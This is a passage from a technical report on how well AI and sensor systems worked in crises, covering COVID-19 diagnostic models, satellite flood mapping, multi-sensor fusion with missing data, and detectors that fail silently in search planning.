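| No test of robustness or sensitivity (deep learning only) | 30 of 37 |

Some datasets used X-rays of children as the uninfected group and X-rays of adults as the infected group. Michael Roberts told the University of Cambridge that a model trained on such data was useful only for telling children from adults. Other public datasets had come to include one another's images over time. One team tested its model on a dataset that already contained its training images, believing it was outside data.

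The university's summary that none of more than 300 models is suitable for diagnosis overstates the evidence. The reviewers set aside most of those papers because they lacked details, such as how the developers had chosen the final model. Some of the models may have been good, though no hospital could have known which. The review also ended in October 2020, so it doesn't cover later work.

The flaws probably harmed few patients directly. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the models his team studied was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors relied on PCR tests and hospitals feared liability. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

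### Coughs and the people who recorded them

Detecting COVID-19 from a phone recording was another popular idea. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers that reported evidence for it, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. For their own study, part of the UK government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 people with PCR results between March 2021 and March 2022. Of these people, 23,514 were infected. The volunteers read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed.

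On a random split of this data, the best model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.846. But many volunteers came from the national testing service, where nearly everybody took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a smaller share of them were infected. Among people recruited through symptoms, the correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. A model could therefore score well just by recognising that somebody sounded ill.

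Coppock and colleagues removed this advantage by building a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched so that each combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and reported symptoms had equal numbers of both. The score fell to 0.619. Training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635, so the drop did not occur simply because the original model had learned an easy signal instead of a strong one. Part of the remaining performance may have come from differences in background noise or from unreported symptoms, although the team's checks on this were inconclusive.

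A public health agency would want to know whether an audio recording adds anything to a questionnaire. In a simulated general population, audio alone scored 0.733, a model using symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and the two together scored 0.787. Adding audio gave a small but statistically clear gain, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. On another team's dataset, the gap between symptoms and audio was wider, with scores of 0.81 and 0.68.

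Whether a gain of this size is worth having depends on what the errors cost. Coppock and colleagues provide a formula for the benefit per test. If a false all-clear does no extra harm, it reduces to

benefit = πs(R − ε) − (1 − π)(1 − c)ε.

Here π is the share of people infected, s is the recall, and c is the specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative. R is the number of infections prevented by isolating one infected person, and ε is the harm of isolating one person, infected or not, expressed as a number of infections.

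In a group of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are infected, a test with 70% recall and 70% specificity finds 14 infected people and sends 294 uninfected people into isolation. If each infected person would otherwise infect one other (R = 1), and isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, the net benefit is about 8 infections prevented. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, because people lose wages or schooling, the same test does net harm equal to about 48 infections.

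*Screening COVID-19 by Swaasa AI platform using cough sounds* reports a recall of 95.45% and a specificity of 73.46%. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures are consistent with the system detecting 21 of 22 infected people, which gives a 95% interval for recall of roughly 78% to 99%. The system also used the patients' symptoms, so its accuracy is not evidence that the coughs themselves contained much information.

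### Fever cameras at the door

In two other cases the sensor reading itself was poor. Health authorities had used thermal cameras to screen for fever since the SARS outbreak of 2003. *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases* (Khaksari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes them as a gold standard for this. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a policy to make them more widely available, according to *Noncontact Sensing of Contagion*.

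Measuring body temperature requires an accuracy of about 0.1 °C, but the most common thermal cameras are accurate to about 2 °C, according to *Statistical Study on Human Temperature Measurement by Infrared Thermography*. A 2 °C error is larger than the temperature difference between a healthy person and one with a moderate fever. The cameras also measure only skin temperature, which drops quickly when a person walks to the entrance in winter.

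FDA researchers got better results with careful procedures. *Infrared Thermography for Measuring Elevated Body Temperature* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes strong potential in cameras set up according to standardised practice, though nobody had yet established the best way to calibrate them. *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by largely the same team, suggests that published results disagree because procedures vary. Conditions at most building entrances differ from those in a clinical study. *Graph–Tabular Latent Fusion for Non-Contact Body Temperature Prediction from Thermal Facial Landmarks*, from June 2026, still lists poor accuracy in uncontrolled settings as an unsolved problem.

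A perfect thermometer would not have helped much either. In *Potential of using facial thermal imaging in patient triage of flu-like syndrome*, a study of 136 patients, only 16% of those infected had a fever on arrival at hospital. If the same share of infected travellers had a fever, and 10 in 1,000 travellers were infected, perfect fever screening would find one or two of those 10.

Flagging anyone whose eye region was warmer than 35.9 °C worked better in the study, identifying 72% of the infected patients while also flagging 14% of the others. Among the 1,000 travellers, this method would find about 7 infected people and raise nearly 140 false alarms. Screeners would also need a camera accurate enough to apply such a precise cut-off.

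### Oxygen readings and darker skin

A pulse oximeter passes two beams of light through tissue, usually a fingertip, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each beam gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* reports that researchers warned in 1990 that this might distort the reading, and that the FDA issued a caution after a similar report in 2020.

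During the pandemic, doctors used blood-oxygen thresholds to decide how severe a case was and who needed treatment. The dangerous error is occult hypoxaemia, in which a pulse oximeter shows a normal value above 92% while the true saturation is below 88%. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study of 26,603 intensive-care patients, in which this happened to 3.6% of White patients and 6.2% of Black patients.

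A manufacturer that tested only the average error would have missed most of the problem. In another study in the same review, of about 151,000 patients, the device read 0.2 points too low on average for White patients and 0.6 points too high for Black patients. But the standard deviation was 6.3 points for White patients and 9.1 for Black patients, so large errors were more common for Black patients.

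Because of these errors, doctors were slower to recognise that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for COVID-19 treatments with an oxygen threshold, according to earlier work cited in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*. A learned triage model that takes oximeter readings as input will inherit the error, and a falsely normal reading gives no sign of it. If developers also use oximeter readings to define severe cases, their accuracy test will count the resulting mistakes as correct answers. Finding these mistakes requires arterial blood samples from patients with a range of skin tones.

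### Faces behind masks

Within months, face recognition recovered some of the accuracy it had lost to masks. Before the pandemic, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already running a public test of algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added digital masks to border-crossing photographs and compared them with unmasked application photographs. Together the sets contained 6.2 million images of a million people.

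This test, published in July, covered 89 algorithms that all predated the pandemic. With the threshold set to accept at most one impostor in 100,000, the best of them failed to recognise about 0.3% of unmasked travellers and about 5% of masked ones. Some others failed on less than 1% of the unmasked photographs but on 20% to 50% of the masked ones.

In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. The table shows the factor by which each kind of mask multiplied the median algorithm's rate of failed matches.

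| Mask coverage | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 | 6 |
| Typical | 25 | 20 |
| Close to the eyes | 36 | 30 |

The median failure rate fell by about a quarter, and some developers cut theirs to a tenth of what it had been. The best algorithms still failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about the same rate as the leading algorithms had reached on unmasked faces in mid-2017. Most algorithms also had a new weakness, accepting impostors 10 to 100 times as often when both photographs showed a mask, perhaps because two masks look alike.

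Developers had advantages here that the X-ray teams lacked. They could make training images by drawing masks on existing photographs, whose labels were already certain, and the area around the eyes still contained enough information to identify most people. NIST never tested real masks, though, so failure rates at a border may differ.

### Did any of the models help?

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports one of the better imaging results. Radiologists had first read 38 X-rays from patients with PCR-confirmed COVID-19 as normal. The model flagged 17 of those X-rays, so a doctor could have isolated those patients sooner. It also detected the disease better than the human readers in the study.

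The estimate is based on 38 images, so the share the model would catch elsewhere could be between about 30% and 60%. The model's value also depends on how many healthy patients' X-rays it flags at the same threshold. The study used stored images, so it cannot show whether patients fared better in a hospital that used the model. A hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the model to find that out.

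Researchers still report high scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, cites experiments with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.95 as a sign of the technology's value. The CT models that Roberts and colleagues found unfit for use had reported scores between 0.70 and 1.00, so a score of 0.95 doesn't show that a model is fit for use unless it was tested on data from other hospitals and the infected and uninfected patients came from the same source.

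### Watching for drift, and preparing for the next outbreak

A model that passes such a test can still become less accurate as patients and equipment change, a problem known as drift. The simplest way to monitor for drift is to track the inputs, such as the brightness of the X-rays or the patients' ages. This can reveal a new scanner, but it may miss a new variant of the virus if the inputs look much the same.

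Hospitals can also track how many patients the model flags, but a rise could come from more infections or more false alarms. Suppose a model finds 80% of infected patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. When 5% of patients are infected, it flags 13.5% of all patients. If infections rise to 20%, it flags 24%. But it would also flag 24% if infections stayed at 5% and a new scanner pushed the false-alarm rate up to 21%. The hospital would need more beds in the first case and would need to stop using the model in the second.

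A hospital can check whether a model is right only by giving a reliable test to a sample of patients, including some whom the model cleared. If doctors send only flagged patients for PCR, nobody will notice the infected patients that the model misses. Testing this sample is hard to justify when tests are scarce, so a hospital should decide the sample's size before an outbreak.

Coppock and colleagues tested their audio model on people who joined after 29 November 2021. Its matched score was 0.621, almost the same as before, so the model, which was weak from the start, had not visibly worsened over time.

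They advise designing a study so that infected and uninfected participants can be matched, and measuring what a model adds to existing methods. Both are easier when systems for collecting data and testing models already exist. England's random-sample survey provided volunteers who had been tested whether or not they felt ill, and NIST could publish its first results on masks in July 2020 because it already had the photographs, algorithms and scoring rules.

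## Which technical measures make up for lost or damaged data?

When cloud hides a flood or dust blocks a camera's view, an agency can use a different sensor, a model that works with missing data, or software that repairs the image. Only a different sensor adds information about the scene, so the other measures can't help much if the existing sensors recorded very little.

### Radar when cloud hides the ground

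Cloud contaminates optical satellite images of the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh for 80% to 90% of July and August, the peak flood season, according to *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026). In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026), Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues tested Prithvi, a large pretrained model from NASA and IBM, on optical images of 19 floods it had not been trained on. Its average F1 score was 0.69 for river floods but 0.56 for floods from tropical cyclones, partly because cloud from the cyclones left fewer usable images.

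Radar can image the ground through cloud because it uses microwaves. The European Union's Copernicus programme uses Sentinel-1 radar images in Global Flood Monitoring, an automatic worldwide service. *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* reports that the service typically delivers a map within five hours of the satellite taking the image. The service is accurate for large floods but less accurate for small ones and in arid regions.

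The five hours don't include the wait for a satellite to pass over. Satellites miss a flood that rises and drains between two passes, and *EuroFlood* (2026), an index of floods mapped by Sentinel-1, warns that whole floods may be missing from its source archive. Satellites can also fail. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021, and the next one wasn't launched until December 2024 (*Towards Digital Twin in Flood Forecasting with Data Assimilation Satellite Earth Observations*, 2025).

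The Copernicus service runs three algorithms on each image and uses the majority result for each pixel. If each algorithm misses 20% of the flooded pixels independently of the others, the majority vote misses only about 10%. The vote still misses 20% if all three algorithms miss the same pixels because the radar echo there doesn't look like water.

### Water that radar misses

Radar flood mapping relies on water returning little signal, as the service's documentation, EODC's *GFM Product Output Layers*, explains. Calm open water does, but in a flooded street the pulse can bounce off the water, hit a wall and return to the sensor, so the water looks bright. In a very deep flood, less of the wall is above the water, so this double bounce weakens and the street can look as it did when dry.

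In *Urban Flood Observations*, Mukherjee, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much water satellite maps miss in towns and cities. They outlined the visible water by hand on optical images of 14 floods, with 3-metre pixels, and compared the outlines with maps made from images taken on the same day.

| Map | Scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA radar model, 10 m pixels | 42 | 86.2% | 46.2% |
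| Mukherjee and colleagues' optical model, 3 m pixels, same scenes | 42 | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Google's optical map, 10 m pixels | 31 | 85.9% | 52.1% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues' optical model, 3 m pixels, same scenes | 31 | 86.4% | 93.4% |

The radar map is usually right where it shows water, but it misses more than half of the water. Double bounce can't be the only reason, because Google's map comes from an optical sensor and misses nearly as much. A 10-metre pixel often covers a street and parts of the houses on both sides, so coarse pixels probably explain much of the missed water. It is hard to say how much, because the two 10-metre maps cover different scenes.

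The 3-metre model had two advantages in this test. It learned from outlines that the same team had drawn, and the test scenes had mostly clear skies. Under heavy cloud, the 3-metre model would have no usable images, while the radar model could still find some of the water.

Radar can also detect flooded streets by comparing the phase of the echoes from two passes. The degree to which the echoes match is called coherence. It is high in a dry district because buildings don't move, and floodwater between the buildings lowers it. *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (2026) lists coherence as a data source for urban flood mapping, alongside radar brightness and optical images. But construction work and moving vehicles also lower coherence, and the method needs a suitable image from before the flood.

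A dense tree canopy weakens Sentinel-1's radar signal, which has a wavelength of about 5.6 centimetres, before it reaches the water. *ALTIS* (2026), a system for estimating flood damage to individual properties, recommends satellites with a 24-centimetre wavelength, which penetrates the canopy better. Optical images don't solve this problem. Kolluru and colleagues found that their optical model's map overlapped the reference by 52% on cropland but by only 4% under trees and in built-up areas. Their references were the Copernicus radar service and an optical water map, which have trouble in the same places, so it isn't clear from the 4% overlap which map missed the water.

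When Hurricane Harvey filled two large reservoirs in Houston in 2017, wind roughened the open water, which returned so much signal that ALTIS classified it as dry land. The suggested remedy is water-level gauges near reservoirs, though the flood in Valencia showed that a gauge may not survive.

Radar also raises false alarms because shadows in steep valleys and smooth, dry or snow-covered ground can look like water. *Recommended Practice*, a guide to flood mapping with Sentinel satellites, says the Copernicus service supplies a mask of areas where such errors are likely. A responder who ignores the mask could assume that an unmapped town is dry.

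### Thermal cameras on warm ground

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. It also works through a good deal of smoke, because most smoke particles are much smaller than the wavelengths it records, which are around 10 micrometres. Fog droplets are often about that size, so thick fog can block a thermal camera. Water and window glass also block it.

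Finding a person in a thermal image depends on the temperature difference between the person and the ground. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Suppose a person's clothing has a surface temperature of 30 °C and radiates as well as the ground does. On ground at 10 °C, the person gives off about 31% more radiation than the ground. On rock that the sun has warmed to 28 °C, the difference is about 3%. On rock at 40 °C, the person gives off 12% less and appears as a dark shape on a bright background. A detector trained on night images, where people are bright, may miss that shape. The contrast also disappears for a time as the rock warms in the morning and again as it cools in the evening.

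Near a fire, the hottest object in view can make everything else hard to see. If a thermal camera spreads 256 shades of grey over a range from 0 to 500 °C, each shade covers about 2 °C, and a person 3 °C warmer than the ground differs from it by only one or two shades. A narrower range restores the contrast, but everything above that range appears uniformly white. Hot smoke also gives off radiation.

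These calculations leave out wind, wet clothing and the distance to the camera, so they can't replace a test on site. A drone team can run this test in a few minutes by photographing a colleague lying in the search area, and repeat it as the ground warms up.

### Models that can do without an input

Adding a sensor helps only if the model can combine its data with the rest. In early fusion, one network takes in raw data from all the sensors, stacked like the colour channels of a photograph. The network can learn detailed relationships between the sensors' data, but it is designed for input from every sensor. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model and a final step combines their outputs, so the system can leave out a sensor. Many designs fall in between and combine the internal descriptions that separate networks produce, as the winning teams in the BRIGHT Challenge did.

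A model with several sensors can still depend almost entirely on one. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) tested five models that label every pixel of a scene, with sensors switched off. Without the colour camera, one model lost about 15.5 points of mean overlap, although it still had depth and laser data. *On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (2025) reports that the loss from missing data in satellite models depends on the task, how much the sources complement each other, and the model's design.

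Developers can reduce this dependence by deleting inputs at random during training, so that the model learns to use whatever remains. *How to deal with missing input data* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a system that predicts river flow from weather data. The system is a forecasting model rather than a perception model, but missing inputs pose the same problem.

The model predicts each day's flow from a year of daily weather, so without special handling, one missing day would disrupt its predictions for the next 365 days. If each of three weather products failed independently on one day in a thousand, only about a third of the year-long records would be complete.

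Gauch and colleagues compared three solutions. One replaces missing values with zero and adds a flag that marks the gap. Another, the masked mean, converts each product into a list of numbers of the same length and averages the lists that are available:

e = Σ mₖ fₖ(xₖ) / Σ mₖ

Here, xₖ is the data from product k, fₖ is a small network that converts it, and mₖ is 1 if the data arrived and 0 if it didn't. The remaining solution, attention, is a weighted average, and the model can adjust the weights to suit the river.

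They tested all three methods on 531 river basins in the United States, using ten years of data that the models had not trained on. In one experiment, they deleted up to 60% of the days from each product at random. Accuracy fell as more days were deleted, at roughly the same rate for all three. In another, they removed one or two products completely and compared the flexible models with models built for only the remaining data. The specialised models were usually better, but their lead over the masked mean and attention was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Replacing missing values with zero tended to do worst. Attention mostly learned to give each product about one third of the weight, as the masked mean does.

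Google uses the masked mean in its operational flood forecasts, which draw on four weather products from four providers. The small loss is encouraging, but the three products in the experiment describe the same weather with similar quality, so each can replace the others well. A radar image is a much poorer replacement for a photograph. The experiment also deleted days at random, whereas a storm may cut off several providers on the day forecasts are most needed.

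### Inputs that arrive damaged

Missing data is easier for a model to handle if it is marked as missing. *MEOX* (2026), a compact model for satellite images, comes with a test that isolates this effect by setting 25%, 50% or 75% of the optical image to zero. One version of the test marks the zeros as invalid, and the other leaves them marked as valid, so the model treats them as real measurements. In the field, a broken data link can also cause missing values to be marked as valid.

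Smoke and muddy water are harder because the software still receives a valid-looking image on time. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) studied this with a camera and a sonar in a test pool. Alam made the camera images progressively darker, murkier and more blurred while leaving the sonar unchanged. The models had to recognise five kinds of object, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.20.

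| Model | Clean images | Worst images |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.621 | 0.461 |
| Sonar alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Simple combination of both | 0.646 | 0.434 |
| Adjustable weights, trained on clean images | 0.621 | 0.375 |
| Adjustable weights, trained on clean and degraded images | 0.634 | 0.615 |

On the worst images, a simple combination of camera and sonar made recognition slightly worse than using the camera alone. Adjustable weights didn't help until the model had trained on degraded images. After that training, the model gave sonar an average weight of 14% on clean images and 41% on the worst ones.

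The sonar may not account for the whole gain from 0.461 to 0.615, because Alam's comparison doesn't include a camera-only model trained on the same degraded images, and such training might have helped by itself. The test set is also small. On the worst images, the best model correctly identified eight objects that the camera-only model had misidentified. Alam simulated the degradation, and the study is a single-author preprint, so it is better evidence for how to train a combined system than for how well one would search a flooded river.

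### Expert rules for what a robot did not observe

In the first round of the DARPA Triage Challenge, Team Chiron used medical knowledge to fill gaps in its robots' observations. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. The team used separate models to detect signs such as bleeding, laboured breathing, wounds and closed eyes. It then combined their outputs using a Bayesian network, a diagram that links conditions and symptoms by probabilities.

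The team had no suitable training data, so it interviewed three emergency specialists and turned their statements into numbers. If the experts said that one condition almost always causes another, as an amputated leg causes severe bleeding, the probability was between 0.8 and 0.95. Moderate links got 0.4 to 0.6. The network multiplies these conditional probabilities:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

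In the network, the parents of a symptom are the conditions that can cause it. If the robot doesn't observe a variable, the network adds up the probabilities over all its possible values.

The calculation also works from symptom to cause. The team set the probability of closed eyes at 0.7 for a casualty with a head wound. Suppose that 20% of casualties have a head wound, and that 20% of the others have closed eyes. If the camera footage shows closed eyes but not whether the head is wounded, the probability of a head wound rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 47%.

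The published results cover two scenarios with 20 casualties, each with nine findings to report.

| | Robots alone | With the Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct findings | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong findings | 30 | 75 |
| Points, open battlefield, out of 132 | 25 | 61 |
| Points, convoy ambush, out of 108 | 16 | 45 |

The system got 53% of all findings right, up from 14%. Of the findings it reported, 56% were right, up from 45%, but the number of wrong findings more than doubled. The contest gave no points for either a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing carried no penalty, whereas a medic might prefer a blank to a wrong report of "no severe bleeding".

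Some of the gain may not depend on the medical rules. The robots never reported on head wounds, yet the network got 15 of 19 right. If most of the casualties had no head wound, answering "normal" every time might have done equally well. Rusiecki and colleagues compare the network only with the robots' own output, so they don't test this possibility. They also leave out a third scenario, a plane crash, because a hardware failure prevented consistent data collection.

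According to Rusiecki and colleagues, dust and blocked views often left the data incomplete, and the network kept working when one of the models failed. They write that their field experience showed the need to test in smoke, dust and debris, but they give no separate scores for those conditions. The network treats each label from the vision models as certain, so it can cope with a missing label, but if smoke causes a false "no wound" label, the network will use that mistake in further inferences. The team plans to pass on each sensor's confidence, so that the network could give more weight to a thermal camera when the colour camera's images are poor.

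### Repairing the image

Dehazing, brightening and super-resolution make a picture look better without another sensor. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what they can achieve:

I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a recorded image can keep or lose information about the scene it shows, but it can't add any.

Brightening a dark image does not recover lost detail. In an 8-bit image that records brightness in proportion to light, a scene at 4.5% of normal light uses about 12 of the 256 levels. Brightening spreads those levels over the full range, but two surfaces recorded at the same level still share one. Saving the camera's raw data, which usually has more levels, helps more than any later correction.

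Super-resolution is riskier for damage assessment. One pixel 25 centimetres wide covers the same area as 100 pixels 2.5 centimetres wide, and many arrangements of tiles and holes have the same average colour. The software generates an arrangement that was common in its training images. If those images showed mostly intact roofs, it may fill a hole with intact tiles, and a damage model would then assess the generated tiles instead of the actual roof.

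Cloud removal poses a similar danger. *UniTS* (2025) describes a model that uses radar images to reconstruct the ground under cloud. When the radar data was missing, image quality fell by 0.85 decibels, equivalent to about 22% more squared error. This loss is moderate, but image quality is a poor guide for flood response. A model that fills in the cloudy area from earlier clear images could produce a sharp and mostly accurate picture of fields as they were before the flood.

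Processing can still help a detector use information already in the image, as flattening the 360-degree view did for the firefighting videos. To find out whether dehazing also helps, an agency should run the detector on the original and dehazed images and count the missed people and false alarms in each set. It should also try a detector trained on hazy images, which may make dehazing unnecessary.

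Even routine cleaning of radar images can affect the resulting flood map. The images contain speckle, a grainy noise that most flood-mapping software filters out first. *Evaluating the effects of preprocessing, method selection, and hyperparameter tuning* (2025) notes that flood studies rarely examine how such choices affect the whole process, from filtering to water depth. A team that changes its filter should therefore check its flood maps again.

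### Computing in the field

Running the model beside the drone team, as Manzini and colleagues recommend, avoids the slow transfer of whole maps. Over a link of 1 megabit per second, a 14-gigabyte map takes about 31 hours to send, while labels for 400 buildings take less than a second. The specialist who checks the labels needs only a small picture of each building, and sending these at 200 kilobytes each would add about 11 minutes. The pictures should include a margin around each building, or the specialist won't notice a misplaced outline.

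Some models need very little computing power. Team Chiron's Bayesian network takes up less than 100 megabytes and gives an answer in under a millisecond on a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist computer from 2016. These figures cover only the rules and exclude the vision models that supply their inputs, which require far more computation.

Large photographs are the main difficulty. Many detectors take images 640 pixels wide. Shrinking a drone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to that width reduces a person 60 pixels tall to about 10. Cutting the photograph into 35 tiles keeps the detail but multiplies the work by 35. At ten tiles a second, a small computer would need almost an hour for 1,000 photographs. The drone has to carry the computer and power it from the flight battery, so a laptop on the ground is often more practical. For damage maps, the laptop must also stitch the photographs together,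 which can take longer than running the model.

Developers can shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely or removing parts of the network. They have to test the smaller version separately on degraded images, because the full model's accuracy score doesn't apply to it. The team also has to download the model and the building outlines before it leaves, while it still has a connection.

Satellites could work in a similar way. *Beyond detection* (2026) presents a proof of concept for onboard analysis, in which one program searches optical images for wildfires and another searches radar images for floods. A language model then writes a short structured report, which takes much less time to send than an image, but a responder who receives only the report can't check it against the image.

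### Measures compared

| Measure | What it repairs | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite radar | Cloud, smoke and darkness | Waiting for a satellite pass; expertise to read the maps | Good for large floods in open country; in towns, one test found 46% of the water |
| Radar with a longer wavelength | Water hidden under trees | Access to other satellites | Sound physics; *ALTIS* recommends it but gives no error rates |
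| Thermal camera | Darkness and some smoke | An extra camera; contrast that changes during the day | Sound physics, but each site needs its own test |
| Training with inputs dropped | A missing data feed | Extra training; a small loss against a specialised model | Good for river forecasts (531 basins); less certain for images |
| Combining sensors, with training on degraded images | One sensor giving poor data | Matched data from both sensors | Weak: one simulated test in a pool |
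| Bayesian network with expert rules | Observations a robot could not make | Experts' time; more wrong answers as well as more right ones | Limited: 20 casualties and one team |
| Dehazing, brightening, super-resolution | Information that is present but hard for the model to use | Amplified noise and invented detail | Weak for detection; image-quality scores don't measure it |
| Computing in the field | A slow or broken connection | Hardware, power and preparation | Clear saving in data sent; smaller models need separate accuracy tests |

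## Can a system tell when it cannot see?

When a drone flies over a sector at dusk and its detector draws no boxes, the screen looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector can't detect people in that light. A failure that leaves no visible sign is called a silent failure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani give the example of a detector that found people in a wilderness photograph but found nobody in the same photograph under the mildest of their low-light settings, with no sign of a problem in its output.

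### What an empty result is worth

Search planners divide an area into sectors and give each one a probability that the missing person is there. An empty result should lower that probability by an amount that depends on the detector's recall. If p is the probability before the flight, r is the recall, and the detector raises no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

p′ = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

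The numerator is the chance that the person is there and the detector misses them. The denominator is the total chance of an empty result. The table starts from a probability of 10% and uses YOLOv11's recall on SARD.

| Condition | Recall | Probability after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.89 | 1.2% |
| Heaviest smoke | 0.39 | 6.3% |
| Strongest low light | 0 | 10% |

Using the clear-weather recall in degraded conditions can send searchers away from the most likely sector. Suppose a valley has a probability of 40% and six other sectors have 10% each. A drone flies over the valley in the strongest low light and finds nothing. A planner who assumes a recall of 0.89 lowers the valley to about 7% and raises each of the others to about 16%, so the valley becomes the last place to look. But the flight provided no information, so the valley is still four times as likely as any other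 sector. After the same result in the heaviest smoke, the valley would fall to about 29% and should still be searched first.

A second flight may not help much. If the two flights miss people independently, two empty results at a recall of 0.39 lower the probability that someone is in a sector from 10% to 4%. But if the same smoke hides the same person both times, the probability stays near 6%, where it was after the first flight.

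The planner may also be unsure whether the detector is working. If there is a 30% chance that it is blind and its recall is otherwise 0.89, an empty result lowers the probability that the person is in the sector from 10% to only 4%. The same result raises the probability of blindness only from 30% to 32%, because a working detector would also find nothing in most sectors. If the person must be somewhere in the search area and every sector comes back empty, the probability of blindness rises to about 80%, but the team learns this only after flying the whole search.

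*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem in the search for an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. The analysts estimated that a ship in range would have had a 77% chance of detecting a beacon. They allowed for damage in the crash and capped the sensors' detection rate at 90%, because manufacturers and operators tend to overestimate it. They still doubted the beacons, so they made a second map of where the wreckage might be, assuming that both had failed.

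Searchers found the wreck in 2011 after one week, in an area that the second map rated highly and the ships had already covered. When investigators connected the recovered beacon to a charged battery, it gave no signal. A. H. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out that area as already searched. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) recommends a single calculation covering both the location and the possibility that the beacons had failed, as in the example with the 30% chance of blindness.

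### Checking the input first

A team can learn little from an empty result about whether the detector could see, so it needs other evidence. The simplest is a direct measurement of the input. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure the surrounding light in flight and warn the operator when there is too little. Image brightness is a poor substitute because automatic exposure brightens dark scenes. Each detector needs its own minimum light level, because in the wilderness photographs Faster R-CNN still found many people at a level where RT-DETR failed to detect them.

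Resolution is also easy to check, because an orthomosaic's file normally records the width of a pixel on the ground. Rejecting maps much coarser than the training images would have kept the model from running on the shrunken Dekle Beach map. Software can mark cloudy pixels in satellite images, and the damage map should then label the buildings under them "not seen" so that they don't appear undamaged.

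Blur and rain are harder to measure. Blur weakens the edges in an image, but a sharp picture of bare sand also has few edges. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found no usable measure for rain, because the streaks add edges while the mist behind them softens others. Contrast can mislead too. Dust hid more people than smoke did at nearly the same contrast, so a check that accepted the smoky images on contrast alone would also have accepted the dusty ones.

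### Does the image resemble the training data?

An image can be bright and sharp but still show a kind of place or damage that was absent from training. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such images. The simplest method flags an image when the network gives its most likely answer a low probability, but neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar images. Other methods use the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes.

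One of these is TARDIS, which Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) describe in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*. It pools activations from training images and a batch of new images, then groups similar activations into clusters. If training images make up less than a set share of a cluster, such as a tenth, it labels the new images in that cluster as unfamiliar. It then trains a small classifier on these provisional labels.

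Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on disasters from xBD. It separated floods in Nepal from floods in the American Midwest almost perfectly, but had more trouble telling two Californian wildfires apart. At the setting that caught 95% of the images from the new fire, it also flagged 27% of those from the familiar one. In a comparison with older methods, Ekim and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for TARDIS over seven tests of changes in place, time or type of disaster. However, their separate results for seven such tests average about 0.95, no better than the best older method.

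These scores measure how well TARDIS separates two sets of images, not how well it predicts where a model will fail. Every new disaster differs from earlier ones in some way, so a warning that appears every time is of little use. There is some evidence that TARDIS's output is linked to accuracy. A model that maps farm fields tended to do badly in countries where TARDIS gave indecisive scores, such as Portugal and Cambodia. TARDIS needs a fair number of new images before it can start, so it suits a satellite scene cut into tiles better than the first minutes of a drone flight.

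### When 80% should mean 80%

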